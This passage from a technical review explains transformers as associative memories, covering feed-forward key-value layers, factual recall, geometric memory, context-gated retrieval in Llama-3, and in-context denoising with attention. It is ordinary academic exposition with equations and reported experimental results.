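The benefit of a true energy is that the computation has a natural end. Krotov and colleagues point out that an ordinary ten-layer network must produce its output after ten steps, however hard the question is. A network that moves towards an energy minimum can run longer on harder inputs, and once it has settled, its output can be read at any time.

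This benefit is harder to get in a language model that processes its tokens in parallel. The energy of an NRGPT token is guaranteed to fall only after all the tokens before it have settled, so a fall is not a reliable signal to stop. Dehmamy and colleagues note that waiting for each token to settle before starting the next would make early stopping reliable but lose the parallel processing that makes transformers fast.

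How much tying values to keys harms performance seems to depend on the model's other constraints. The harm was small when each layer had its own weights, but the energy form reduced performance substantially in NRGPT, which uses a single block for all its processing. A plausible reason is that separate layers can specialise, with some matching tokens and others moving information between them, so no single head needs a free value matrix. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and the two studies also differ in their baselines, data and position encodings.

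The sizes of the models limit all of these conclusions. The NRGPT language models, which use one energy at every depth, reached 128 million parameters, and those with a learned $\eta$ are not guaranteed to lower the energy. The models with a separate energy for each layer reached 256 million. The largest model in any of these comparisons had 354 million parameters, or about 405 million with its table of velocities, and it kept free value matrices.

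## Patterns stored in the weights, and how context selects among them

A language model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" returns a word that is not in the prompt. The association must come from the trained weights, and the prompt only determines which of many stored associations the model retrieves. This is the simplest account of where a transformer's stored patterns come from. The Energy Transformer stores such patterns in a separate feed-forward term. In an ordinary transformer, they can also be stored in the attention step.

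### Feed-forward layers as lists of keys and values

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, interpreted the two matrices of such a layer as a list of pairs. Row $i$ of the first matrix is a key $k_i$, and row $i$ of the second is a value $v_i$. For a token with vector $x$, the layer returns

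$$\operatorname{FF}(x) = \sum_i \max(0,\; x \cdot k_i)\, v_i .$$

A feed-forward layer has the same form as attention but no softmax, so its key-value pairs do not compete, and it can return hundreds of values together or none at all. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* that setting negative scores to zero, as ReLU does, separates the right pair from the rest much less sharply than attention's exponential does.

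Geva and colleagues tested the interpretation on a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled ten of the 4,096 keys in each layer and collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students in natural language processing then looked for patterns shared by at least three of a key's passages. They found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16 the patterns were more often topics, such as television shows. The method shows what activates a key most strongly, but it can miss inputs that activate the key moderately.

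The values were harder to interpret. Multiplying a value by the model's output matrix gives a score for every word in the vocabulary, so a value can be read as a prediction of the next word. Geva and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring word was the one that followed the key's best-matching passage. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. In the upper layers the rate rose to 3.5%, thousands of times the rate for random words but only about 140 of a layer's 4,096 pairs. Some pairs did act as simple rules. One value in layer 15 predicted "part", and "part" was the next word in 92% of its key's 50 best-matching passages, as in "owing in large part".

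A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the word that the whole layer ranked highest was not the top-ranked word of any single pair. The layer therefore usually blends many stored values instead of retrieving one. Individual pairs are still useful units for studying a model. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares them with sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split a model's activations into recognisable features, and finds the pairs nearly as easy to interpret.

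### Layers that learn the query or the memory

In a feed-forward layer, the query comes from the input and the stored patterns are learned during training. Ramsauer and colleagues built three kinds of network layer that differ in where the query and stored patterns come from, but all use the same Hopfield update.

| Layer | Queries | Stored patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Hopfield | computed from the input | computed from the input or an additional set |
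| HopfieldPooling | trained, the same for every input | computed from the input |
| HopfieldLayer | computed from the input | a fixed set, which can be trained |

The Hopfield layer is ordinary attention. HopfieldPooling keeps a trained query in its weights and takes the stored patterns from the input. Ramsauer and colleagues used it to infer a person's immune status from about 300,000 immune-receptor sequences, comparing the query with every sequence to find the few that are informative. On real data the network scored 0.832, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, slightly above the best conventional method's 0.825.

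Only HopfieldLayer keeps the stored patterns themselves in the weights. It can also store a whole training set, with each pattern consisting of an example $z_i$ followed by its label $t_i$. The key matrix selects the example and the value matrix selects the label. The output is an average of the labels, weighted by how closely each stored example resembles the query. In two drug design tests, where the memory contained the training molecules, this method matched or beat the best results published at the time.

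Training can also adjust the stored examples, so they are no longer copies of the data. Krotov and Hopfield obtained blurred digits in a similar way in 2016. A pattern in the weights may therefore be a remembered example, a prototype or a feature that many examples share, and the retrieval formula is the same for all three.

### Fixed entries in the attention list

A designer can also add trained patterns to the list that an attention head searches. According to Geva and colleagues, Sukhbaatar and colleagues did this in 2019 by moving the feed-forward parameters into the attention layers as persistent key-value pairs. Each head compares its query with the input tokens and with trained keys that are the same for every input. The design worked in practice, although Geva and colleagues note that it explains little about what feed-forward layers do in a standard transformer.

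Once moved, the pairs share a softmax with the tokens, so their weights depend on the context. A feed-forward layer adds its values whatever the tokens contain, but a persistent pair receives much less weight if some token matches the query well, and more if none does. On the energy landscape, the persistent keys create wells that are present for every input, and the tokens add wells specific to that input.

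An ordinary transformer can have a fixed entry without this design. Under causal masking, the first token attends only to itself, so its key and value in every layer depend only on the weights and the token. If every input begins with the same marker, its keys and values are the same in every prompt. Many language models direct a large share of their attention to the first token even when its content is irrelevant, and researchers call such a token an attention sink.

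The usual explanation is that softmax weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to put its weight somewhere. Suppose a query has a score of 10 with the sink and 0 with each of 1,000 other tokens. The sink then receives 96% of the weight, and if its value is small, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. If one of the other tokens scores 14 instead, it takes 98% of the weight and the sink's share falls to about 2%. The sink thus works as a threshold that other tokens have to beat, and its small value is useful because it keeps the head's output small when none of them do.

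### Associations written into the value matrix

Even a head without fixed entries can return information that the prompt lacks, because the value matrix determines what each token contributes. The matrix can map the vector for "France" to the vector for "Paris" instead of copying "France".

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, analysed how many such associations a matrix can store. Let $e_x$ be the vector of input token $x$, let $u_y$ be the vector of output token $y$, and let $f(x)$ be the output that belongs to $x$. The memory is a sum of outer products:

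$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top .$$

This is Hopfield's storage rule with two different vectors in each pair, which makes the memory heteroassociative. If the input vectors have length one, then $We_x$ is $u_{f(x)}$ plus crosstalk from the other pairs. One step of gradient descent from zero produces this matrix if the loss only rewards a high score for each correct output.

For random vectors of dimension $d$, the matrix can store on the order of $d^2$ pairs, up to logarithmic factors, as long as no two inputs share an output. Hopfield's network could store only a number of patterns proportional to its number of neurons. The capacities differ because Hopfield's network had to reproduce the pattern itself, whereas a language model only has to give the right token the highest score.

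With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 pairs, for example, the crosstalk in $We_x$ is about three times as long as the correct vector, so the output is mostly crosstalk. But because the crosstalk points in a random direction, it changes the score of any particular token by only about 0.1. The correct token scores about 1, well above the others.

The outer products can also differ in strength. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a construction by Bietti and colleagues that multiplies each product by the logarithm of the probability that one token follows another. Given a token, the matrix returns a score for every possible next token, so it stores a table of token-pair statistics.

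Nichani and colleagues then showed how a transformer with one attention layer can use these memories to recall facts. Each prompt in their task contains a subject, such as "France", and a relation, such as "capital", among irrelevant tokens. The query and key matrices make the last token attend only to the subject and the relation. In one construction, the value of "France" is the sum of the vectors of all answers that concern France, and the value of "capital" is the sum of the vectors of all capitals. Paris is the only answer in both sums, so it gets the highest score. In another construction, attention passes on the two tokens unchanged, and a feed-forward layer maps the pair to the answer.

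In both constructions, the number of parameters that store the facts must grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts, and a lower bound shows that no method can do much better. Small models trained on the task showed the same scaling and could compensate for a smaller feed-forward layer with more attention parameters.

The construction without a feed-forward layer matters most for the origin of values. The model computes the value of "France" anew for each prompt, but the result is a list of answers that training attached to the word, so a value can be newly computed without containing any new information.

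Training stores these associations in stages. Nichani and colleagues trained a simplified model on 16 subjects and four relations with eight possible answers each. The loss first fell to the level of a model that ignores the subject and guesses among the relation's eight answers, stayed there for a while, then fell to zero. In the intermediate stage, a model asked for the capital of France would name a random country's capital, which they describe as a form of hallucination. They leave open whether large language models store facts using the same constructions.

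In many cases the association runs from a group of tokens to one answer. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, built a task of this kind, in which each token stands for a string of bits, such as 001. The tokens in a prompt tend to differ from the answer in few bits, but the answer itself does not appear among them. Jiang and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can solve the task with the value matrix

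$$W_V = \sum_t w_t \Big(\sum_{t' \in N_1(t)} w_{t'}\Big)^{\!\top},$$

where $w_t$ is the vector of token $t$ and $N_1(t)$ contains the tokens that differ from $t$ in one bit. Each token in the prompt then votes for its neighbours. If the prompt contains 001, 010 and 100, the token 000 gets three votes, while 011, 101 and 110 get two each. With the identity as the value matrix and unrelated token vectors, the tokens would vote only for themselves, and 000 would get no votes.

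Trained models behaved similarly. Replacing their value matrices with the constructed one did not reduce accuracy much, and the two matrices had similar low-rank approximations. Fixing the value matrix at the identity and training everything else lowered accuracy when prompts were short. These models had a single layer, so attention operated on the tokens' original vectors. In a deeper transformer, the vectors multiplied by the value matrix also contain what earlier layers added.

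### A list of pairs or a map

An outer-product memory treats token vectors as arbitrary labels and stores all the associations in the matrix between them. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, found evidence for a different kind of storage, in which the vectors themselves record how items are related. They write the score that connects items $u$ and $v$ in the two cases as

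$$\Phi(u)^\top W\, \Phi(v) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Phi(u)^\top \Phi(v),$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is the vector of $u$. The first is an associative memory, a lookup table that contains only the pairs seen in training. The second is a geometric memory, in which two items can be close even if they never occurred together.

The experiment used a network of points with thousands of separate branches running out from one centre. The models memorised every link between neighbouring points. For three-quarters of the branches, they also learned to give the full path from the centre when shown the end point. The test was to give the paths of the remaining branches, which the models had seen only as separate links.

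The first step out of the centre is the hardest to predict. A model with a lookup table would have to trace the branch back from the end point to the centre, one point at a time, before producing its first output. If training rewards only the correct first step, the model gets no credit for tracing part of the branch, and the learning time should grow exponentially with the branch's length.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues report that the models still reached 100% full-path accuracy on the unseen branches, both with 5,000 branches of length 5 and with 10,000 of length 6. With 10,000 branches of length 10, accuracy was 40%, compared with 0.01% for guessing a branch. Some models trained only on the first step also predicted it perfectly.

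The model could do this because, in the vectors it learned, the end point of each branch lay closer to the first point of its own branch than to those of other branches. It could therefore choose the neighbour of the centre that best matched the end point, using a single comparison instead of a chain of lookups. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the vectors at random values, which leaves only the lookup table, the models failed at this kind of task.

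The usual explanations for such structure do not fit:

- **The training task.** The same geometry appeared in models that learned only the individual links and never saw a path.
- **Lack of room.** With frozen vectors and one trainable layer, the same architectures could memorise small networks of points as a lookup table.
- **Ease of learning.** On small networks the lookup table formed within two training steps, while the geometry took about 100.
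- **Compactness.** For sparse networks like these, a lookup table needs about as many bits as a geometry.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found part of the answer in a simpler model that has no matrix between the two vectors. Its vectors aligned with the leading eigenvectors of the table of links, even with more dimensions than points and no penalty on large weights. Multiplying the table by itself several times counts routes of several steps, and the same eigenvectors dominate the result. A model that keeps mainly these directions therefore learns about distant connections from local links alone. The full transformer's geometry was less tidy than the simple model's, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that the transformer mixes geometric with associative storage.

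Jiang and colleagues had found a related structure in their task. When the token vectors had fewer dimensions than there were tokens, the similarity of two vectors fell steadily with the number of bits in which the tokens differed. With more dimensions than tokens, the models performed well even if the vectors stayed at their random starting values. Noroozizadeh and colleagues disagree with the suggestion that geometry matters only when dimensions are scarce, since geometric structure also formed in wide models in their experiments.

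Geometric storage would complicate the retrieval theory, because the earlier guarantees require a pattern to be well separated from its competitors, and a geometry places related items close together. In Hopfield terms, the ability to infer unseen connections could come with more blending of related patterns and a greater risk of retrieving a neighbour of the right item. Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect similar problems when editing single facts, because changing one vector affects its relations to many others.

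The evidence comes from small and medium-sized models trained on abstract networks of points. For the largest networks, the training data also had to contain each link in both directions. Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept that a lookup table is enough to describe how transformers store unconnected facts, and they think it is far from obvious that their results extend to natural language. It also matters that the network is fixed, since models trained in the same way fail when each prompt contains a new network of the same shape, even a tiny one. The geometry is thus a property of memories that training writes slowly into the weights, and the keys and values of a single prompt did not substitute for them.

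### Context as a gate on retrieval

Whichever form the storage takes, retrieval depends on the rest of the prompt as well as the query. Jiang and colleagues showed that this context can easily cause errors. GPT-2 correctly places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, but it answered "Chicago" after the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" was added. They then tested 21,919 factual prompts, placing before each one an instruction not to think of a particular wrong answer. This made GPT-2, Gemma and LLaMA-2 more likely to prefer the wrong answer, and repeating the instruction strengthened the effect. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma handled the word "not" somewhat better. These models are older and smaller than current ones, but the failure is what one would expect if each token raises the scores of the answers associated with it, regardless of what the sentence means.

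Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, describe the influence of context as a separate part of an associative memory. Their model contains $N$ fixed memories $\zeta^1, \dots, \zeta^N$ and gives each of them a gate, a number $s_\mu$ that the context raises or lowers. At retrieval, the score of memory $\mu$ for the query $q$ is

$$r_\mu = \zeta^\mu \cdot q + \lambda s_\mu ,$$

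and a softmax with inverse temperature $\beta$ turns the scores into weights. The coupling strength $\lambda$ determines how much the gates matter. At $\lambda = 0$ the model is an ordinary modern Hopfield network.

The gates help by increasing the separation between the target and its competitors. Choraria and colleagues define two gaps for a target $\mu$:

$$\Delta_{\text{raw}} = \zeta^\mu \cdot q - \max_{\nu \ne \mu} \zeta^\nu \cdot q, \qquad \Delta_{\text{gate}} = s_\mu - \max_{\nu \ne \mu} s_\nu .$$

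The effective gap is $\Delta = \Delta_{\text{raw}} + \lambda \Delta_{\text{gate}}$. The target's score exceeds every other score by at least this amount, and by more if the query and the context have different runners-up. As in ordinary retrieval, this lead puts a floor under the target's weight, which is at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + (N-1)e^{-\beta\Delta}} .$$

Solving for the gap gives the retrieval theorem. The target receives a weight of at least $1 - \epsilon$ if

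$$\Delta_{\text{raw}} + \lambda \Delta_{\text{gate}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{(1-\epsilon)(N-1)}{\epsilon} .$$

One simulation uses 50 memories and $\beta = 3.5$, so giving the target 90% of the weight requires a gap of 1.74. If the memories are random vectors of length one in ten dimensions, they are so crowded that even a perfect cue gives the target a lead of only about 0.4. At $\lambda = 4$, gates that favour the target by 0.34 make up the difference. If a misleading context makes the gates favour a competitor, $\Delta_{\text{gate}}$ is negative, and a stronger coupling makes retrieval worse.

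In the simulation, accuracy rose with $\lambda$, most clearly when the query was moderately noisy. However, the context was a second noisy copy of the target memory, often cleaner than the query, so it helped identify the answer itself. A real prompt often indicates only the kind of answer to expect.

In the full model, gates of similar memories also suppress one another, with strength $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ exceeds a critical value, which is 1 if there are more memories than dimensions, a single gate wins even if the context favours none. Retrieval also feeds back into the gates, so a memory that starts to win opens its own gate further. This feedback adds a term proportional to $\lambda^2$ to the scores.

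Choraria and colleagues proved that the combined system has exactly one fixed point if the coupling is weak enough. For the simulation's settings, the condition requires $\lambda$ below about 0.72, but the simulation used values from 1 to 16. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a single fixed point at those values, though there may still be only one, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

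### The test in Llama-3

Choraria and colleagues looked for gating in a real transformer, the 32-layer language model Llama-3-8B. They used the rows of its unembedding matrix as memories. Each row corresponds to one token in the vocabulary, and the token's score is the dot product of its row with the model's final vector. The memories are therefore stored in the weights and are the same for every prompt.

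For each query they recorded the model's internal vector twice, once with worked examples in the prompt and once without. Averaging the difference over many queries gave a context vector $\bar c$, which keeps what the examples have in common and loses the details of any one query. The score of token $\mu$ was $\zeta^\mu \cdot q + \lambda\, \zeta^\mu \cdot \bar c$, where $q$ is the vector without examples.

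On SST-2, a task of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, this reached about 86% accuracy, compared with about 95% for the model with the examples in its prompt. A single averaged vector thus recovers most of the benefit of the examples. The 86% is the best result over many combinations of layers and values of $\lambda$, so a setting chosen in advance might do worse. Accuracy was much lower on two tasks with four and six categories, although the model's own accuracy with examples was lower there too.

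Two further results are consistent with context selecting among stored patterns. Choraria and colleagues decoded the model's vectors layer by layer and found that examples narrowed the plausible tokens to the possible labels in the later layers, whereas many tokens remained plausible without examples. On factual questions, a context vector from correct examples raised the probability of the right answer, and one from deliberately wrong examples shifted probability to competing answers.

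One of the test's simplifications affects how to interpret the 86%. In the full model, a trained matrix translates the context into gates, but the test used the identity matrix instead. The score therefore equals $\zeta^\mu \cdot (q + \lambda \bar c)$, which is ordinary retrieval with a shifted query. The result is consistent with gates that reshape the energy landscape, but it fits equally well with a context that moves the query across an unchanged landscape. Earlier work steered language models by adding similar vectors to their activations, and its success can be explained without gates.

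Choraria and colleagues also left out the feedback term, because a single transformer layer does not repeat its update. This leaves untested their prediction that retrieval and gating reinforce each other, which would distinguish their theory from simple addition. They set the suppression strength $\alpha$ to zero because the rows of a real unembedding matrix are so unevenly distributed that almost no value of $\alpha$ is stable. Llama-3 therefore narrowed to a few labels without the mechanism that produces winner-take-all selection in the theory, so the narrowing may have a different cause.

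All the answers in these tests were single tokens. In a longer answer, each new token joins the context and could change the gates for the next one, so selection errors might build up or get corrected. The tests also used unembedding rows as the memories. These rows act at the model's output, so the results do not show whether the keys inside an attention head work the same way. The labels were all words the model already knew. Gates over fixed memories can only choose among patterns stored in training, so a prompt that introduces an invented name has to supply the pattern itself.

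## Prompt tokens as the stored patterns

A prompt supplies new patterns most directly when each token's vector serves, almost unprocessed, as its own key and value. Each prompt then creates a new memory with its own energy landscape. In this account, the trained weights store no patterns and only determine how the query is compared with the tokens and how selective that comparison is.

Schaeffer, Zahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Associative Memory and Probabilistic Modeling*, built on the idea that new data can change a landscape at once. Most networks that learn to output an energy lack this ability, because their training data affect only the weights. Schaeffer and colleagues trained a causal transformer to output a single number at each position, the energy $E(x \mid D)$ of a data point $x$ given the set $D$ of points before it. Low energy stands for high probability:

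$$p(x \mid D) = \frac{e^{-E(x \mid D)}}{Z(D)} .$$

The normalising factor $Z(D)$ takes too much computation to evaluate, so the model was trained with contrastive divergence, which lowers the energy of real data points and raises the energy of points the model generates with Langevin dynamics.

On synthetic data, the energy landscape became sharper with more points in the prompt, although the weights stayed fixed. But the energy was the output of a six-layer network, so the experiment does not show whether the points acted as stored patterns inside any attention layer. That question is easier to answer with a smaller model.

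### A denoising task for one layer

Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-Context Denoising with One-Layer Transformers*, designed a task in which an attention layer has to remove the noise from a query. To make each prompt, they choose a probability distribution at random from some family and draw $L+1$ points from it, each a vector of $n$ numbers. The first $L$ points form the context. The last point becomes the query after Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_Z^2$ is added to each coordinate. The loss is the mean squared error between the layer's output and the last point without the noise.

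Every prompt has a new distribution, so the weights cannot store it and the layer has to infer it from the context. The context tokens do not include the clean version of the query, so the best answer is usually not a stored pattern, whereas recall in Hopfield's sense aims to retrieve one.

For a known distribution $p$, Bayesian statistics gives the best possible answer. It is the average of all the points that could have produced the query $\tilde x$, weighted by their probability:

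$$f(\tilde x) = \frac{\int x\, e^{-\lVert x - \tilde x\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_Z^2}\, p(x)\, dx}{\int e^{-\lVert x - \tilde x\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_Z^2}\, p(x)\, dx} .$$

Smart and colleagues worked this out for three families of distributions.

**Subspaces.** The points lie in a random $d$-dimensional subspace, such as a plane through the origin, and have Gaussian coordinates of variance $\sigma_0^2$ within it. The best answer is

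$$f(\tilde x) = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_Z^2}\, P\tilde x ,$$

where $P$ projects onto the subspace. The projection removes all the noise that points out of the subspace, and the factor in front shrinks the rest to allow for the noise that remains. The expected squared error is $d\,\sigma_0^2\sigma_Z^2/(\sigma_0^2+\sigma_Z^2)$.

The points are spread evenly over a randomly oriented sphere of radius $R$. The best answer is the average over the sphere with each point $x$ weighted in proportion to $e^{x \cdot \tilde x/\sigma_Z^2}$.

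In the clustered case, the points come from several Gaussian clusters with centres $\mu_a$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$. If the clusters are very tight and their centres are equally far from the origin, the best answer is an average of the centres with weights proportional to $e^{\mu_a \cdot \tilde x/\sigma_Z^2}$.

### Why attention can give the best answer

The layer computes $W_1 X \operatorname{softmax}(X^\top W_2\, \tilde x)$, where the columns of $X$ are the context tokens and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are trained matrices. It does not know $p$, but it has $L$ samples from it. Replacing the integrals with sums over these samples gives each token $x_i$ a weight proportional to $e^{-\lVert x_i - \tilde x\rVert^2/2\sigma_Z^2}$. The square in the exponent expands to

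$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x_i - \tilde x\rVert^2 = x_i \cdot \tilde x - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x_i\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \tilde x\rVert^2 .$$

The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax. On a sphere all the tokens have the same length, so the middle term cancels too. What remains is

$$X \operatorname{softmax}\!\big(X^\top \tilde x/\sigma_Z^2\big),$$

which is the attention layer with $W_1$ equal to the identity and $W_2$ equal to the identity divided by the noise variance. As the context grows, the sum approaches the integral and the layer approaches the best possible answer. The same weights work for every sphere, whatever its orientation, because the context tokens show where it lies.

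When the tokens lie in a subspace, they differ in length and the best answer is a linear function of the query, so a softmax is unsuitable. Linear attention omits the softmax and computes $\tfrac{1}{L} W_1 X X^\top W_2\, \tilde x$. With a long context, $\tfrac{1}{L}XX^\top$ approaches $\sigma_0^2 P$, and the layer is optimal if $W_1 = \alpha I$ and $W_2 = \beta I$ with $\alpha\beta = 1/(\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_Z^2)$.

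Smart and colleagues trained such layers from six random initialisations on 800 prompts, using vectors of 16 numbers and contexts of 500 tokens. Both matrices converged to multiples of the identity, and the loss approached the lowest possible. For subspaces, the product of the two learned multiples was 0.327, against a predicted 1/3.

For clusters, the learned $\beta$ was about 5.1, whereas the formula for clusters of zero variance gives 10. A likely reason is that the clusters have some width. A query then differs from its cluster's centre because of the cluster's spread as well as the added noise, so the best $\beta$ for choosing among centres falls to $1/(\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_Z^2)$. A smaller $\beta$ also makes the softmax average over more of the 500 tokens, which gives a better estimate of each centre. This second effect depends on context length, so the gap might narrow with more tokens.

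The result supports the idea that prompt tokens can be the stored patterns. Since the matrices are multiples of the identity, the keys are scaled copies of the tokens. Training contributed little more than an estimate of the noise level.

### Why one step is better than many

The trained softmax layer takes one gradient step of size $\alpha$ on the energy

$$E(s) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \sum_{i=1}^{L} e^{\beta x_i \cdot s} + \frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert s\rVert^2 ,$$

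starting from the query. With $\alpha = 1$, as on spheres, this is the energy of Ramsauer and colleagues without its constants. The linear layer does the same with a sum of squared dot products, as in Hopfield's 1982 energy. Earlier theory treated one update as a good approximation to full convergence. In this task, convergence gives a worse answer than the single update.

A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose that half of the context tokens are $+1$ and half are $-1$, and that the noise has variance 0.5. For a query $\tilde x$, the layer with $\beta = 2$ returns $\tanh(2\tilde x)$, which is the estimate of the clean token with the lowest mean squared error. If the update is repeated, every positive query converges to about 0.957.

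| Query | After one update | Expected squared error | After convergence | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.197 | 0.96 | 0.957 | 1.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.380 | 0.86 | 0.957 | 1.19 |
| 1.0 | 0.964 | 0.07 | 0.957 | 0.07 |

A query of 0.1 is very weak evidence about whether the clean point was $+1$ or $-1$, so the answer 0.197 is appropriately close to 0. The converged answer is close to $+1$, as if the query were near-certain evidence for it. The expected error of the converged answer is greater than 1, the error of always answering 0. When the query is clear, the two answers are almost equally good.

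For subspaces, further updates destroy the information by shrinking the state. The first update removes the noise outside the subspace, and each later one only multiplies the state by $\sigma_0^2/(\sigma_0^2+\sigma_Z^2)$ again. With $\sigma_0^2 = 2$ and $\sigma_Z^2 = 1$, that factor is 2/3, so less than 2% of the state is left after ten updates.

Smart and colleagues illustrated the case of spheres with 30 tokens on a circle. If tokens covered the whole circle, the energy would have a circular trough of even depth, and a state descending into it would keep its direction. With 30 random tokens the trough is uneven, so a state that keeps descending slides along it into the nearest dip, and queries from a range of directions end at the same point. After a single step, the state has reached the trough but still points in roughly the same direction as the query.

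The advantage depends on the task. Iterating would do no harm if the clean query were one of the context tokens and those tokens were well separated.

### The prototype or a copy of one example

In the denoising task the context tokens are clean and only the query is noisy. Alemanno (2026), in *Attention over noisy examples*, studied a memory in which the stored patterns are noisy too. Each of the $K$ hidden prototypes is a random vector of $n$ entries equal to $+1$ or $-1$. The memory holds only $M$ unlabelled noisy examples of each prototype, and each entry of an example agrees with its prototype with probability $(1+r)/2$. The query is a fresh example, and the output is the sign of each entry of the attention average. The output can resemble the hidden prototype, which counts as generalisation, or reproduce a stored example, which counts as memorisation.

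With 100 prototypes of 1,000 entries each, 16 examples of each prototype and $r = 0.49$, about 74% of an example's entries are correct, while a majority vote over a prototype's 16 examples would get almost 99% right. The dot product of the query with an example of its own prototype is about 240 on average, and with any other example it is about 0. Both vary by roughly 30 from example to example. Attention can carry out the majority vote if $\beta$ is large enough for the 16 relevant examples to outweigh the 1,584 irrelevant ones, but small enough that the random differences of about 30 among the relevant examples have little effect on their weights.

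Alemanno turned these two requirements into a formula. At low $\beta$, the weight on the other prototypes' examples is about $(K-1)e^{-\beta n r^2}$ times the weight on the right ones. The wrong examples point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, so relative to the signal they contribute noise of variance $(K-1)(1+\rho)e^{-2\beta n r^2}$. Here

$$\rho = \frac{1-r^2}{Mr^2}$$

is the variance that remains in the majority vote itself. Setting the two variances equal gives the lower limit for $\beta$. The upper limit is the point where the softmax begins to put most of the weight within the right group on one or a few examples:

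$$\frac{\ln\big[(K-1)(1+\rho)/\rho\big]}{2nr^2} \;<\; \beta \;<\; \sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{n(1-r^2)}} .$$

In the example, $\beta$ must lie between 0.013 and 0.085, which corresponds to 13 and 85 for vectors of length one.

In simulations with these settings, the output matched the prototype best when $\beta$ was about 1.4 times the lower limit, with about 96% of entries correct. At the lower limit, 93% were correct even though the right group had only about a fifth of the attention weight, because the rest was spread over 99 other groups whose contributions cancelled. Far above the upper limit, the layer returned the stored example closest to the query, and only 76% of entries matched the prototype.

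The lower limit falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$ and the upper limit in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so longer vectors leave more room for error. The upper limit is about four times the lower limit at 250 entries and ten times at 4,000. The number of prototypes matters little because it appears only inside a logarithm. In one comparison, when Alemanno increased the number of prototypes to half the number of entries, attention kept an overlap of 0.90 with the prototype, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The overlap for a classical Hopfield network fell to 0.38, even though that network used the labels to average the examples of each prototype before storing them.

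Repeating the update gave worse results here as well. With 4,000 entries and 16 examples per prototype, the iterated network reached the prototype only when $\rho$ was below about 0.06, which requires examples with at least about 86% of their entries correct. With noisier examples, it ended on one of the stored examples. A single update came close to the prototype over a much wider range of $\rho$.

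The random vectors in this theory have one prototype per group, but real categories are less simple. Alemanno stored 256 images of each class from the standard datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and assigned each new image to the class with the most attention weight. Accuracy peaked when $\beta$ was more than twice the theory's upper limit, reaching 90% for digits and 80% for clothing. Comparing each image with one majority-vote prototype per class gave only 71% and 62%. At the best $\beta$ for each dataset, the layer averaged about three digits or ten items of clothing. A handwritten 7 with a crossbar resembles other crossed 7s more than an average 7, so a vote among its close neighbours is more useful than a vote of the whole class. The accuracies are slightly inflated because Alemanno chose the best $\beta$ on the test images.

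The retrieval theorems of Ramsauer and colleagues require individual patterns to be separated from one another. Here only groups of patterns need to be separated, because blending the patterns within a group produces the right answer. $\beta$ determines how large a group the layer blends.

The training task influences the $\beta$ a model learns. In a further experiment, Alemanno trained the stored vectors as well as $\beta$, starting with one slot for each example. The head had to reconstruct each training example from a corrupted copy. The slots stayed close to the examples, but the learned $\beta$ was 2.4 to 10 times the best value, which lowered the overlap with the hidden prototype by a median of 0.11 and by as much as 0.31. Setting $\beta$ by hand afterwards restored the overlap. Looking up a single slot reduces the training error in this task because the target is in the memory. Smart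 and colleagues trained on targets that were absent from the context, and their layer learned a $\beta$ below the formula's value. The two results are consistent if training on stored targets favours copying and training on absent ones favours blending, although the experiments differ in many other respects.

### A whole document as one stored pattern

In these examples the layer has to infer from similarity alone which tokens belong together. Tokens in a long prompt may also carry a mark of the passage they come from. *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (Kawata and Suzuki, 2026) analysed this case for documents so long that a probability distribution over tokens describes each one completely. The stored pattern is then the distribution, and the tokens are samples from it.

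Each token has two parts, $x = (v, z)$. The vector $v$ is a tag shared by all the tokens of a document, such as its topic, and $z$ is the token's own content. The context is an equal mixture of $I$ documents, and the query contains only the tag of one of them. The correct answer is a number that depends only on that document's distribution, such as a score for how positive its language is.

Kawata and Suzuki proved that a transformer with two attention layers can learn this task. The first feed-forward step turns the content of each token into $D$ features. Attention then compares the tag in the query with the tags of all the tokens, so its weight falls almost evenly on the tokens of the matching document. The values carry the features, and the output is their average over the document. A final feed-forward step computes the answer from these $D$ averages.

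The proof assumes that the tags have length one and that no two tags have a positive dot product. Under these assumptions, with ten documents of equal size, at least 94% of the weight goes to the right document when $\beta = 5$ and at least 99.9% when $\beta = 10$. Linear attention cannot easily concentrate its weight like this, because its scores grow only in proportion to the match.

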